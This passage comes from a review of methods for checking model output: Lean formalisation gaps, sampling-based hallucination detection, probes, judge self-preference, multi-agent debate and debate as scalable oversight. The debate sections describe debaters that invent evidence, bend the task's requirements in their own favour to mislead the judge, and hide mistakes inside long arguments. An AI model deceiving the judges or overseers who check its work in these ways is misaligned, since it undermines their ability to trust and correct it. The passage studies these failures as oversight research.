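This matters more as models produce more mathematics than people can read. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in October 2026, and about 45% came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). People had to check the other nearly 400 by reading them. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*.

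The proof checker Lean will reject a proof if a wrong sign breaks one of the steps. But if the wrong sign is in the statement being proved, and that statement is still provable, Lean will accept a proof of it. Lean checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but only a reader can confirm that the statement means what the author intended.

Small slips are enough to open this gap. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. To state that there are infinitely many of them, one can write:

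For every number N there is a number p such that p > N **and** both p and p + 2 are prime.

Now suppose the author writes this instead:

For every number N there is a number p such that, **if** p > N, then both p and p + 2 are prime.

This is trivially true, because p can equal N, in which case p is not greater than N and the condition after "if" is false. Lean would accept a correct two-line proof of this statement, but the proof would establish nothing about primes. A formula copied from a textbook may also have a different meaning in Lean in cases its author never considered, because in Lean's standard mathematics library, dividing by zero gives zero, and so does subtracting 5 from 3 in the natural numbers.

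The same thing happens with software. A specification for a sorting function might require the output to be in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and a proof checker will accept a proof that it does. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

Authors can guard against such slips by proving simple consequences that should follow from the statement, and by trying to prove things that shouldn't. If the twin-prime statement can also be proved for "p and p + 1", something is wrong, because 2 and 3 are the only primes that differ by 1. Two people can also write the formal statement separately and then prove that their versions are equivalent. Someone still has to read the statement critically, but this is far easier with a few lines of definitions than with a proof of several hundred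 pages.

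## Asking the model to check itself

When there is no document to search or test to run, the only evidence about an answer comes from asking the same model again, asking it differently or looking inside the network. These methods can reveal that a model lacks a fact, but they can't supply one it has never learned.

### Comparing several answers

When a model answers the same request several times, facts it has learned tend to recur, while made-up details tend to vary. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) uses this to detect false statements. It samples several more answers to the same request and checks each sentence of the original answer against them. On 238 passages written by GPT-3, mostly about individual people, it identified false sentences better than the methods it was compared with. In the most accurate version, a language model judges whether each sample supports each sentence. This takes a lot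 of computation, since checking ten sentences against twenty samples requires 200 judgements.

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues brought to wide notice in *Nature* in 2024, expresses the spread of a set of answers as one number. A program groups the answers by meaning, putting two in the same cluster if each implies the other. "1931" and "The bridge opened in 1931" belong together. "The early 1930s" goes elsewhere, because 1931 implies it but it doesn't imply 1931. If p_k is the share of answers in cluster k, the semantic entropy is

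H = −Σ p_k ln p_k.

Suppose a model answers the question about the bridge ten times, giving 1931 seven times, 1932 twice and 1913 once. Then

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80.

Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten with different meanings ln 10, or 2.30. *HalluScan* (2026), a comparison of detection methods, divides by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which is 0.35 in this example. *OpenHalDet* (2026), another comparison, weights the answers by how probable the model found them instead of counting them. Without the clustering step, ten different wordings of "1931" would look like complete uncertainty.

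The score applies to the question rather than to each answer, so the system would report the same 0.80 whether it showed the user 1913 or 1931. Ten samples can also miss mild uncertainty. If a model gives a different answer 10% of the time, all ten samples will still agree in 35% of cases.

Generating the samples takes most of the computation. Sorting ten of them can also require up to 90 judgements about whether one answer implies another, although a small specialised model can make these. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses Bayesian statistics to reduce the computation needed for the estimate.

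### Errors that repeat

If a model's guesses at an unknown birthday are spread evenly over the year, two of them match only once in 365 times, so sampling several answers easily exposes the guessing. Sampling misses a misconception learned in training, because the model gives the same wrong answer each time.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They took a model's most likely answer to each question and sampled 15 more. If the first answer was wrong and all 15 samples had the same meaning as it, they called it a self-consistent error. They tested several detectors on these errors and, separately, on errors where the answers varied in meaning. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on science questions. Each figure is the chance that the detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right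 one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations.

| Detector | Repeated errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probability the model gave its answer | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Probe trained on trivia questions | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Probe trained on science questions | 0.79 | 0.92 |

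The result in the first row is almost true by definition. Repeated errors have no spread, while right answers sometimes have a little, so a detector that measures spread rates the right answers as slightly more likely to be wrong. The drop in the other rows is more informative, because those methods don't compare samples and still did worse.

In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, or slightly more. Suppose a small model makes 30 varying errors and 10 repeated ones, and a larger model makes 10 of each. Sampling then misses a quarter of the small model's errors but half of the larger one's.

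Reasoning seems to have a similar effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning, so nothing else differed between the two modes. Each model answered 1,171 mathematics and multiple-choice problems eight times in each mode. Althoubi then calculated how often two wrong answers to the same problem match. For example, if three of the eight answers are correct, three are wrongly 12 and two are wrongly 15, the figure is (3×2 + 2×1)/(5×4) = 0.4.

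With reasoning on, wrong answers matched more often in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five tests). On one set of mathematics problems, agreement among wrong answers rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger. Many of the individual differences are uncertain. But when Althoubi looked only at problems on which each mode produced at least two wrong answers, they still matched more often with reasoning on in all nine comparisons that had enough data.

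Reasoning also made errors much rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the eight answers were right fell from 37% to 14%. But agreement between samples is less useful for detecting the errors that remain. Althoubi cites a result from Ding that, on a set of hard science questions, GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time when more than 80% of its samples agreed. That figure is approximate because it comes from students' runs that didn't record the exact model version.

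Weighting the samples by confidence didn't help. Althoubi tried seven such methods on eight models and five tests, and none of the 280 combinations beat a plain majority vote once he corrected for the number of comparisons. For the smaller Qwen3 model, a high probability for the final answer indicated a correct answer with reasoning off but a wrong one with reasoning on. Sampling also takes a lot of compute with these models. Each answer in the experiment could use 32,768 tokens, so eight answers could use about 262,000.

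### Asking about one fact at a time

A system can ask the model about individual facts in its draft instead of repeating the whole request. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) does this in four steps. The model writes a draft, lists questions that would test it, answers them, and revises the draft where the answers don't match it. In the simplest version, the model writes the questions and answers in one go. In the "factored" version, it answers each question separately, without seeing the draft, so that it can't copy mistakes from it.

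If a model's draft biography says that Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize in Medicine, a good verification question is "In which subject did Marie Curie win the 1911 Nobel Prize?", because "Was it Medicine?" would suggest the wrong answer. If the model knows the fact but made a mistake while writing a long text, it will answer "Chemistry" and can correct the draft. If it doesn't know, it may invent another subject, and the disagreement is at least a reason to delete the claim. But if it has learned the wrong subject, it will repeat the error and the draft will pass. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes this objection for specialised fields such as engineering, and combines self-verification with retrieval.

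Drafting, planning and revising take one call each, and six verification questions asked separately take six more, so the fair comparison for these nine calls is with nine ordinary attempts.

### Asking the model to reconsider

The simplest self-check is to ask the model to review its answer and fix any mistakes. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that models of the time struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that their answers sometimes got worse.

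Reconsidering can easily lower a model's accuracy when most of its answers are already right. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and reconsidering fixes 20% of its wrong answers but spoils 10% of its right ones. It fixes 6 answers and spoils 7, so its score falls to 69. At 90% accuracy, a second look raises the score only if the model is more than nine times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

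Later work has complicated this result. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the middle of models' own reasoning and let them continue. Many open models, including some without special training in long reasoning, corrected the errors, sometimes explicitly and sometimes by returning to the correct reasoning without mentioning the error. Silver and colleagues suggest that reasoning models amplify an ability that was already there. However, a planted error may be easier for a model to notice than a mistake that follows from its own beliefs. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) uses the term "blind spot" for a model's failure to correct an error in its own text when it corrects the same error in someone else's.

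Reasoning models do much of their checking before they answer, which is probably one reason the Qwen3 models made fewer errors with reasoning on. But Althoubi cites work by Ghosal and colleagues in which forcing a model to reason past its natural stopping point made its answers more varied and less accurate. Other studies Althoubi cites found that reasoning raises confidence more in wrong answers than in right ones, so a model that has checked its work at length may be harder to correct when it is wrong.

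### Whether models favour their own work

A model that checks its own answer is judging its own work. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng define self-preference as a model scoring its own text above others' when human readers consider them equally good.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models judge pairs of answers that two other models had rated as nearly equal, showing each pair in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer both times in 74% of pairs, compared with 43% for similar answers by other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19% of pairs and others' in 42%. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' and three were close to neutral. Llama 3.2 3B showed no bias, but this was because it almost never chose the same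 answer in both orders.

Stronger models were not reliably fairer judges. Making the judge compare relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity one by one reduced the bias by about a third on average. But most of the tasks involved writing or explaining, so these results may not carry over to judging facts.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that much apparent self-preference is ordinary uncertainty. A model that couldn't answer a question may also fail to recognise the right answer, and will then choose its own wrong one fairly often. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and judges often chose that one too. About half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance, and on average uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the measured effect. Some bias remained.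 In the Qwen2.5 family, the corrected bias on open-ended requests rose from roughly zero for the 3-billion-parameter model to 12 percentage points for the 32-billion-parameter one.

The right remedy depends on the cause. Using a different judge can remove a model's bias towards its own text, but if the first judge chose a wrong answer because it couldn't recognise the right one, its replacement also needs more knowledge of the subject.

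### Reading the activations

Probes use a model's internal activations instead of asking it questions. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on a model's activations for sentences labelled true or false. Tan and colleagues did the same with the activations at the last token of each answer. Running a probe takes little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway, but it requires access to the network's internals, which customers of closed models don't have.

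The probe also needs labelled answers on a similar subject. Training on trivia rather than science lowered its score on repeated science errors from 0.79 to 0.73 for Llama 3.1 8B. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a probe on the semantic entropy of sampled answers instead of truth labels. Once trained, this probe needs only a single answer to make its prediction, but it predicts disagreement between answers, so it should also miss errors that the model always repeats.

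Tan and colleagues got better results by having a second model read the answer and training another probe on that model's activations. For Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the score on repeated science errors from 0.79 to 0.87. When the much larger Qwen2.5 72B read answers from Qwen2.5 7B, the best combination used none of the smaller model's activations. This suggests that a model's activations often contain no sign of an error it makes consistently, and that the evidence has to come from a model that doesn't make the same mistake.

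### When detection is possible in principle

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask whether any program could reliably tell if a model hallucinates. They start with a list of possible worlds, each represented by the set of statements that would be true in it. K is the set for the real world, and G is the set of statements the model can produce. The model hallucinates if G contains any statement that is not in K.

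The detector receives true statements one at a time, and every true statement eventually appears. It can also check whether a given statement belongs to G or to any of the possible worlds. After each statement it guesses whether the model hallucinates, and it succeeds if its guesses are all correct from some point on. It has unlimited computing power, and its examples contain no mistakes.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that such a detector exists exactly when a learner reading the same statements could eventually work out which world is real. If the learner can identify the real world, a detector can compare the model's statements with it. If a detector exists, the learner can treat each possible world as a model's output and use the detector to discard worlds that contain something false. It also discards worlds that lack a statement it has read. Dana Angluin's 1980 work implies that few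 collections of worlds allow this kind of learning.

A museum catalogue shows the difficulty. Its items are numbered from 1, and the numbering may stop anywhere or go on for ever. A model claims that every number has an item. After reading entries 1 to 50, the detector can't tell whether entry 51 exists. An adversary can repeat old entries whenever the detector judges the claim true, and add a new one whenever it judges the claim false. The detector will either settle on the wrong verdict or keep changing its verdict for ever.

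(The paper's own example, in which the true statements are the multiples of an unknown number, doesn't work. The greatest common divisor of the numbers read so far eventually settles on the unknown number, so a detector can succeed there. The theorem is unaffected.)

Labelled errors change the answer because they identify false statements. In the new version, the detector eventually sees every statement, true or false, with a correct label. It reports that the model doesn't hallucinate until it finds a statement that is labelled "false" and that the model can produce. It then reports that the model hallucinates, and never has to revise that verdict. For example, if the catalogue ends at 50 and the model can produce "item 51 exists", the detector will eventually see that statement labelled "false". This method works for every list of possible worlds.

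The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. If the model is sound, the detector will be right from the start, but it can never establish that no false statement is still to come. The verdict also applies to the whole model, while a user wants to know about one answer. The impossibility result rules out only a detector that is eventually always right, so it is compatible with sampling's success at catching many errors. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a reliable detector needs and whether it could work if some labels were wrong.

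## Setting models to criticise and debate one another

Asking a model the same question again rarely exposes a falsehood it has learned, but a second model may have learned the correct answer or spot a flaw in the first model's reasoning. In cross-examination, one model questions another to reveal contradictions. In multi-agent debate, several models read one another's answers and revise their own. In debate before a judge, two models defend opposing answers, and a person or another model decides between them.

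Each procedure takes several model calls, which could instead generate independent answers for a simple vote. Much of the research since 2023 is about whether discussion between models improves on such a vote.

### The procedures step by step

Cohen, Hamri and colleagues introduced cross-examination for language models in *LM vs LM* (2023). An examiner model receives a claim and writes questions related to it. The model that made the claim answers them, and the examiner asks follow-up questions, then rules on whether the claim is true. Suppose a model states that Judge Marsh decided Harlow v. Dean in 1987, though neither the judge nor the case exists. The examiner asks which court heard the case and when Marsh became a judge. If the model replies that she was appointed in 1992, at least one of its statements is false. Cohen and colleagues found that this method exposed false claims better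 than earlier methods on four tests. However, a contradiction doesn't show which statement is wrong, and a false but consistent story passes.

Multi-agent debate became popular with *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), by Du, Li and colleagues. Several models, often copies of the same one, first answer a question separately. Each then receives the others' answers and reasoning and writes a new answer. After a fixed number of rounds, a vote or a final model call produces the result. With N models and T rounds of revision, generating the models' answers takes N × (T + 1) calls. Du and colleagues reported more accurate arithmetic and biographies than a single model produced.

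In debate before a judge, two models each defend an assigned answer. They write opening arguments and reply to each other for a few rounds, then the judge reads the transcript and picks an answer. Each debater is meant to win, whereas the models in a multi-agent debate are usually meant to agree.

Researchers use the term "debate" loosely. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* and point out that the founding papers differ on whether debaters must reach a consensus and whether a debate needs a judge. In most systems, every model reads the others' full answers and the debate ends with a vote. Motger and colleagues conclude that researchers chose this design by convention rather than by comparing it with alternatives. A result for "debate" may therefore hold for only one design.

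### Does debate beat a vote?

Suppose three models are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, all three are right 51.2% of the time and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time, so a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If they always err on the same questions, the vote is right 80% of the time, no better than one model. A debate starts with the same individual answers, so it is worth having only if its result is more accurate than the vote.

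Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, made this comparison with five copies of a small open model on seven tests, including arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine and common sense. The table shows average accuracy for the version in which every model reads all the answers.

| | Model calls | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote among five answers | 5 | 76.9% | 72.4% |
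| Debate with two rounds of revision | 15 | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate with five rounds of revision | 30 | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Voting beat debate while using a third of the calls or fewer. For Qwen, the whole gap comes from the arithmetic test, on which voting scored 99% and two-round debate 76%. On the other six tests the two were nearly equal, at 73.2% and 73.4%. For Llama, voting was still about 2.5 points ahead when arithmetic was excluded. In a smaller experiment with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, debate and voting were again nearly equal.

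Choi and colleagues explain this with a model of how debaters learn from one another. Each debater's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer, and each answer it reads adds one to the matching count. Suppose five debaters each start with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of answering correctly. A debater that reads all five answers will on average see three right and two wrong, which raises its counts to 6 and 4 and leaves that chance at 60%. If all five are right, the chance rises to 80%, and if only one is, it falls to 40%, but on average it doesn't change. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. A majority vote among the five initial answers, however, is right 68% of the time.

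This theory leaves out the weighing of arguments, which debate is supposed to contribute. Its debaters only count answers, so a sound proof has no more influence than a bare assertion. The theorem shows what happens if models treat one another's reasoning as votes, and the experiments suggest that small models come close to doing so.

Other comparisons at equal budgets are less one-sided. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, cites work by Wunderlich and colleagues in which debate or aggregation did better at some budgets and repeated sampling from one model did better at others.

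### When arguments change answers

Logic puzzles are a promising subject for debate because one model can demonstrate another's mistake. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) used puzzles in which each player is a knight who always tells the truth, a knave who always lies, or a spy who may do either. The models had to work out every player's role from what the players said. In the main set-up, three different small models each proposed a full solution, argued about one player at a time, and could revise their answer for that player after each discussion.

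The average model solved 35% of the four-player puzzles before the debate and 77% after it. For eight players, the share rose from 23% to 45%. These gains are far larger than any in Choi and colleagues' tests, and a model that merely counted the others' answers would be unlikely to produce them. But the procedure takes about 30 calls for a four-player puzzle and 54 for an eight-player one, and Wu and colleagues mainly compare the results with the models' first attempts rather than with another method that uses as many calls. For example, 30 calls could produce 30 complete solutions to a four-player puzzle, and a short program could discard any that contradict the players' statements.

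The vote before the debate was an even weaker baseline. It solved only 17% of the four-player puzzles, half as many as the average model, probably because voting on each role separately combined parts of incompatible solutions.

Wu and colleagues also measured how often models conformed to the majority. Models that began a round in a correct majority stayed right in over 97% of cases, while those that began in a wrong majority seldom ended up right. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 34.4% of the time, GPT-5-mini 30.0%, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in one of its teams, 3.6%. Reversals of a wrong majority were rare, but they contributed more to final accuracy than any other kind of change.

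Conformity can help, since the majority is usually more reliable than any one member. Choi and colleagues tested explicit rules for following the majority. In one version, a debater kept its answer whenever it matched the majority, and in another it adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both raised Qwen's average in the two-round debate from about 73% to 76%, just short of the plain vote's 76.9%. In a version that would be impossible in practice, because it requires knowing the right answers in advance, any debater that reached the right answer kept it permanently, and five rounds of debate reached 83%. Debaters evidently find right answers that the group then abandons, and following the majority recovers only those that a vote would have found anyway.

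Asking debating models to collaborate may work better than asking them for consensus. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), Chen, Niu and colleagues had pairs of models look for mistakes in GPT-4's answers. They compared debates aimed at agreement with "collaborative" ones, in which each debater had to supply evidence the other had missed, admit when the other was right, and look for weaknesses in its own claims. A program checked that the debaters' quotations were exact.

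They scored the results with F2, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are faulty) with recall (the share of faulty answers that get flagged) and gives recall more weight. Over ten runs, GPT-4o-mini scored 81.0 alone and Llama 3.1 70B scored 77.3. Together they scored 82.1 when seeking consensus and 83.5 when collaborating, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. When GPT-4o-mini worked with a much weaker partner, which scored 62.4 alone, both kinds of debate did worse than GPT-4o-mini alone.

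Chen and colleagues also let the two models vote repeatedly. The vote levelled off at an F2 score of about 82, even with 28 calls, and the collaborative debate scored higher with fewer calls. This is some of the best evidence that discussion can beat a vote without using more calls, though the lead is small and F2 is a generous measure. A checker that flagged every answer would score 83 if half of the answers were faulty.

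Visible disagreement between models is poor evidence that they are reconsidering their answers. Qian had committees of two or three recent models discuss 50 opinion questions and told them to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Models reported strong agreement in 71–96% of their replies under friendly instructions but only 10–19% under hostile ones. Yet their final choice matched their first in more than 92% of cases, whichever models took part. Opinion questions have no right answer, so these models had less reason to change their answers than models arguing about a fact. Still, a heated transcript may reflect the prompt rather than a thorough check.

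### Better answers with worse reasons

Most studies of debate count right answers, but a debate can reach the right answer and still give the reader false reasons. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026) checked both the answers and the reasons. They compared four models working alone with three group designs built from copies of the same model: a debate, a panel whose moderator kept only what at least two of three members supported, and a hierarchy in which three models rewrote the proposals of three others. The three tasks, with 200 items each, were answering medical exam questions, answering questions about patients' discharge notes, and finding unsupported statements in discharge summaries. Another model split every explanation into claims and judged them.

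The groups got better task scores than the single model in 23 of 36 comparisons. Hallucination in the explanations clearly fell in only four comparisons, all for GPT-5.4-mini, and clearly rose in eight, all for the other three models. In the remaining 24, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

On the exam questions, debate lowered the share of claims that were false or impossible to confirm from 15.3% to 14.3% for GPT-5.4-mini, but raised it from 29.7% to 35.1% for the small Llama 3.2 3B. Increasing the groups from three models to seven made little difference.

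The model that wrote the final answer mattered much more. When GPT-5.4-mini took over that step in the Llama hierarchy, the share of claims that contradicted a medical reference fell from 14.8% to 4.4%. But GPT-5.4-mini's share was 4.2% when it worked alone, so the six Llama calls before it did not measurably reduce its contradictions.

Jang and colleagues suggest that debate helps models that can use criticism. When they showed each model the false claims in its own explanations, GPT-5.4-mini cut its contradictions by 53%, while Llama 3.2 3B made no measurable improvement. The pattern is suggestive, but it comes from four models, and DeepSeek-V4.1-flash doesn't quite fit: it corrected errors the researchers pointed out, yet working in a group raised its share of unconfirmable claims. The researchers also identified the errors for the models, whereas debaters have to find them.

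### Debate before a judge

Debate was originally proposed to help people supervise a system that knows more than they do, rather than to reduce hallucination. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei argue that refuting a lie is easier than sustaining one.

Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a 300-page lease allows subletting, and the judge has time to read one page. The honest debater quotes clause 41, which forbids it. The other must claim that a later clause overrides it, and the honest debater asks which one. Each exchange narrows the dispute until it depends on a single page that the judge can read. The honest debater has the advantage because refuting any one step of the false argument is enough to defeat it.

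Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from computer science. A judge with limited time who checks one side's argument can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle problems in PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is a much larger class. It includes finding the winner of many strategy games. In a small demonstration, a classifier had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Letting an honest player and a dishonest one choose the pixels raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

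A dishonest debater can exploit its opponent's limits by building a long argument with a hidden mistake, so that the honest debater is sure the conclusion is false but can't find the faulty step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a procedure to address this problem, in which one model breaks the claim into parts and the other assigns each part a probability. In market making, which also grew out of debate, one model predicts the judge's eventual verdict while another tries to change it.

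The most encouraging experiment is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Khan, Hughes and colleagues. Two models read a story and defended different answers to a question about it. The judge couldn't see the story but could see which of the debaters' quotations came from it. Model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without debate. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate.

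In the same year, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues extended the test to mathematics, code, logic and images in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who argued for a randomly assigned answer, right or wrong. They also did better with debate than unaided when the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't, but the results were mixed when the debaters had no such advantage. Stronger debaters helped the judges, but less than earlier work had suggested, and Qian notes that extra turns brought no significant benefit.

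Later results have been less favourable. Chen and colleagues adapted Kenton and colleagues' design to find mistakes in GPT-4's answers, with one of the debating models also acting as the judge. GPT-4o-mini's F2 score fell from 81.0 when it worked alone to 62.1 when it debated Llama 3.1 70B, and to 42.9 when it debated a weaker opponent. More rounds of debate made the results worse. The debaters misread the task's requirements in their own favour, invented evidence and made overconfident claims, which misled the judge.

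Chen and colleagues also prove that a contest for the judge's vote guarantees nothing in the worst case. If the judge ignores the arguments, the debaters gain nothing by making informative ones, and if the arguments carry no information, the judge is right to ignore them, so neither side has a reason to change. Chen and colleagues accept that this is compatible with the success of Khan and colleagues, because they prove only that such a deadlock can happen.

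The two sets of results probably differ because of what the judge can learn and check. A judge who can't see the story learns a lot from genuine quotations, and lying about the text is risky when the honest debater can quote the passage that refutes the lie. But if the judge already has the answer under review, two more opinions about it add little, and persuasive arguments can lead the judge to abandon a correct verdict. A system can reduce this risk by verifying quotations before the judge sees them, as in Khan and colleagues' debates and the collaborative debates, but only when there is a document to quote.

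### Models trained to find faults

In a simpler arrangement, one model writes a critique and the reader makes the decision. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out problems in code. Contractors made the training material by inserting mistakes into model-written code and describing each one, so the trainers knew what a good critique should mention.

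On code with naturally occurring errors, human raters preferred the model's critiques to people's in 63% of cases. The model also caught more mistakes than the contractors OpenAI paid to review code. It found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless, even though most of those tasks didn't involve code.

The critic also reported faults that didn't exist. When a critic is trained to find problems, a longer list of complaints will catch more real faults but also include more imaginary ones. An invented fault can do lasting damage if it leads the reader to change something that was right. Contractors working with the critic found about as many mistakes as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so people filtered out some of its false alarms.

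A reader can often test a criticism of code by running the program on the input that supposedly breaks it, but checking a criticism of a historical claim requires a source. Without one, the reader has only the two models' opinions. The critic's confidence doesn't help much either. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) had one model argue for an essay's grade and another attack the argument, then used the probabilities the models gave their own words to predict which arguments had critical flaws. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.80 for the model that proposed an argument but only 0.63 for the one that attacked it. The experiment covered only essay grading, but it suggests that a model can be as confident in an unsound objection as in a sound one.

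### Errors that models share

All these procedures need at least one participant that doesn't make the mistake, so they are less effective when models' errors are correlated, meaning that different models tend to get the same questions wrong in the same way.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistake, using two large collections of multiple-choice results. In the first, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choices. In the second, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

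*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a higher figure. Models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select it.

Some of this agreement may come from the tests. If the answer key is wrong, every model that gives the correct answer is marked wrong in the same way, which would make accurate models look more correlated than they are. Multiple choice can also exaggerate the problem, because it offers all the models the same plausible wrong answers. These effects probably don't explain all of the agreement, since models also fail together on problems without answer options.

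Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, translated the correlation into a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. If k models have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391 this gives 2.2, and no number of further models with the same correlation could raise it above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of the items.

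The panel did no better than its best member, which scored 71.8%, and on two similar tests it did worse. But identifying the best member requires questions with known answers. The nine models averaged 67.5%, so the vote gained 4.5 points over a model picked at random. The *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a comparison in which weighting votes by each model's confidence helped slightly, provided the system first corrected the models' confidence. In Kohli's tests, cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges.

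The average correlation between pairs of models doesn't determine how well a group can do. For example, three models might each get two of four yes-or-no questions wrong. In one group, the models miss questions 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 1 and 4. In another, they miss 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 2 and 3. Every pair in both groups shares exactly one mistake, so the pairwise correlations are identical, but a majority vote gets three questions right in the first group and only one in the second. No method of choosing among the first group's answers can get question 1 right, because all three models miss it, while in the second group at least one model is right on each question.

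Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, turns this into a general limit. If every model in a group is wrong on a share β of the questions, no vote or other method that picks one of their answers can be right on more than 1 − β of the questions. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of the 330 problems in a standard mathematics set, or 5.2%, more than twice the share predicted from pairwise correlations. On graduate-level science questions without answer options, the share was 12.7%.

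A debate can escape this limit if the discussion leads to an answer that none of the models gave at first. That is plausible for a logic puzzle, where one model may have half the solution and another the rest, but much less likely for a birthday that none of the models learned in training.

Using a checker from a different company is the usual advice for avoiding shared mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that shows how much this can help. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that two checkers wrongly accept, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

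p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The table applies it to a first checker that wrongly accepts 20% of false claims.

| Second checker wrongly accepts | Correlation | False claims that both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4.0% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |

The correlations of 0.36 and 0.26 are Gorbett and colleagues' averages for pairs from the same family and from different families, across 15 open models. In this example, changing family lowers the share of false claims that both checkers accept by 1.6 points, while halving the second checker's error rate lowers it by 3.5. The benefit of mixing families was smaller in their data. With one method, the share was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, and with another it was slightly higher across families. Gorbett and colleagues' figures come from classifiers that read the models' activations,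 so the results may differ for written verdicts. They suggest that accuracy should take priority over independence when choosing a second checker.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove that two models share some errors without knowing the right answers. They ask both models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models accept both statements, both have accepted a falsehood. The test gives only a minimum number of shared errors, because it can't distinguish two models that consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one from two models that are right.

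### Giving the debaters different evidence

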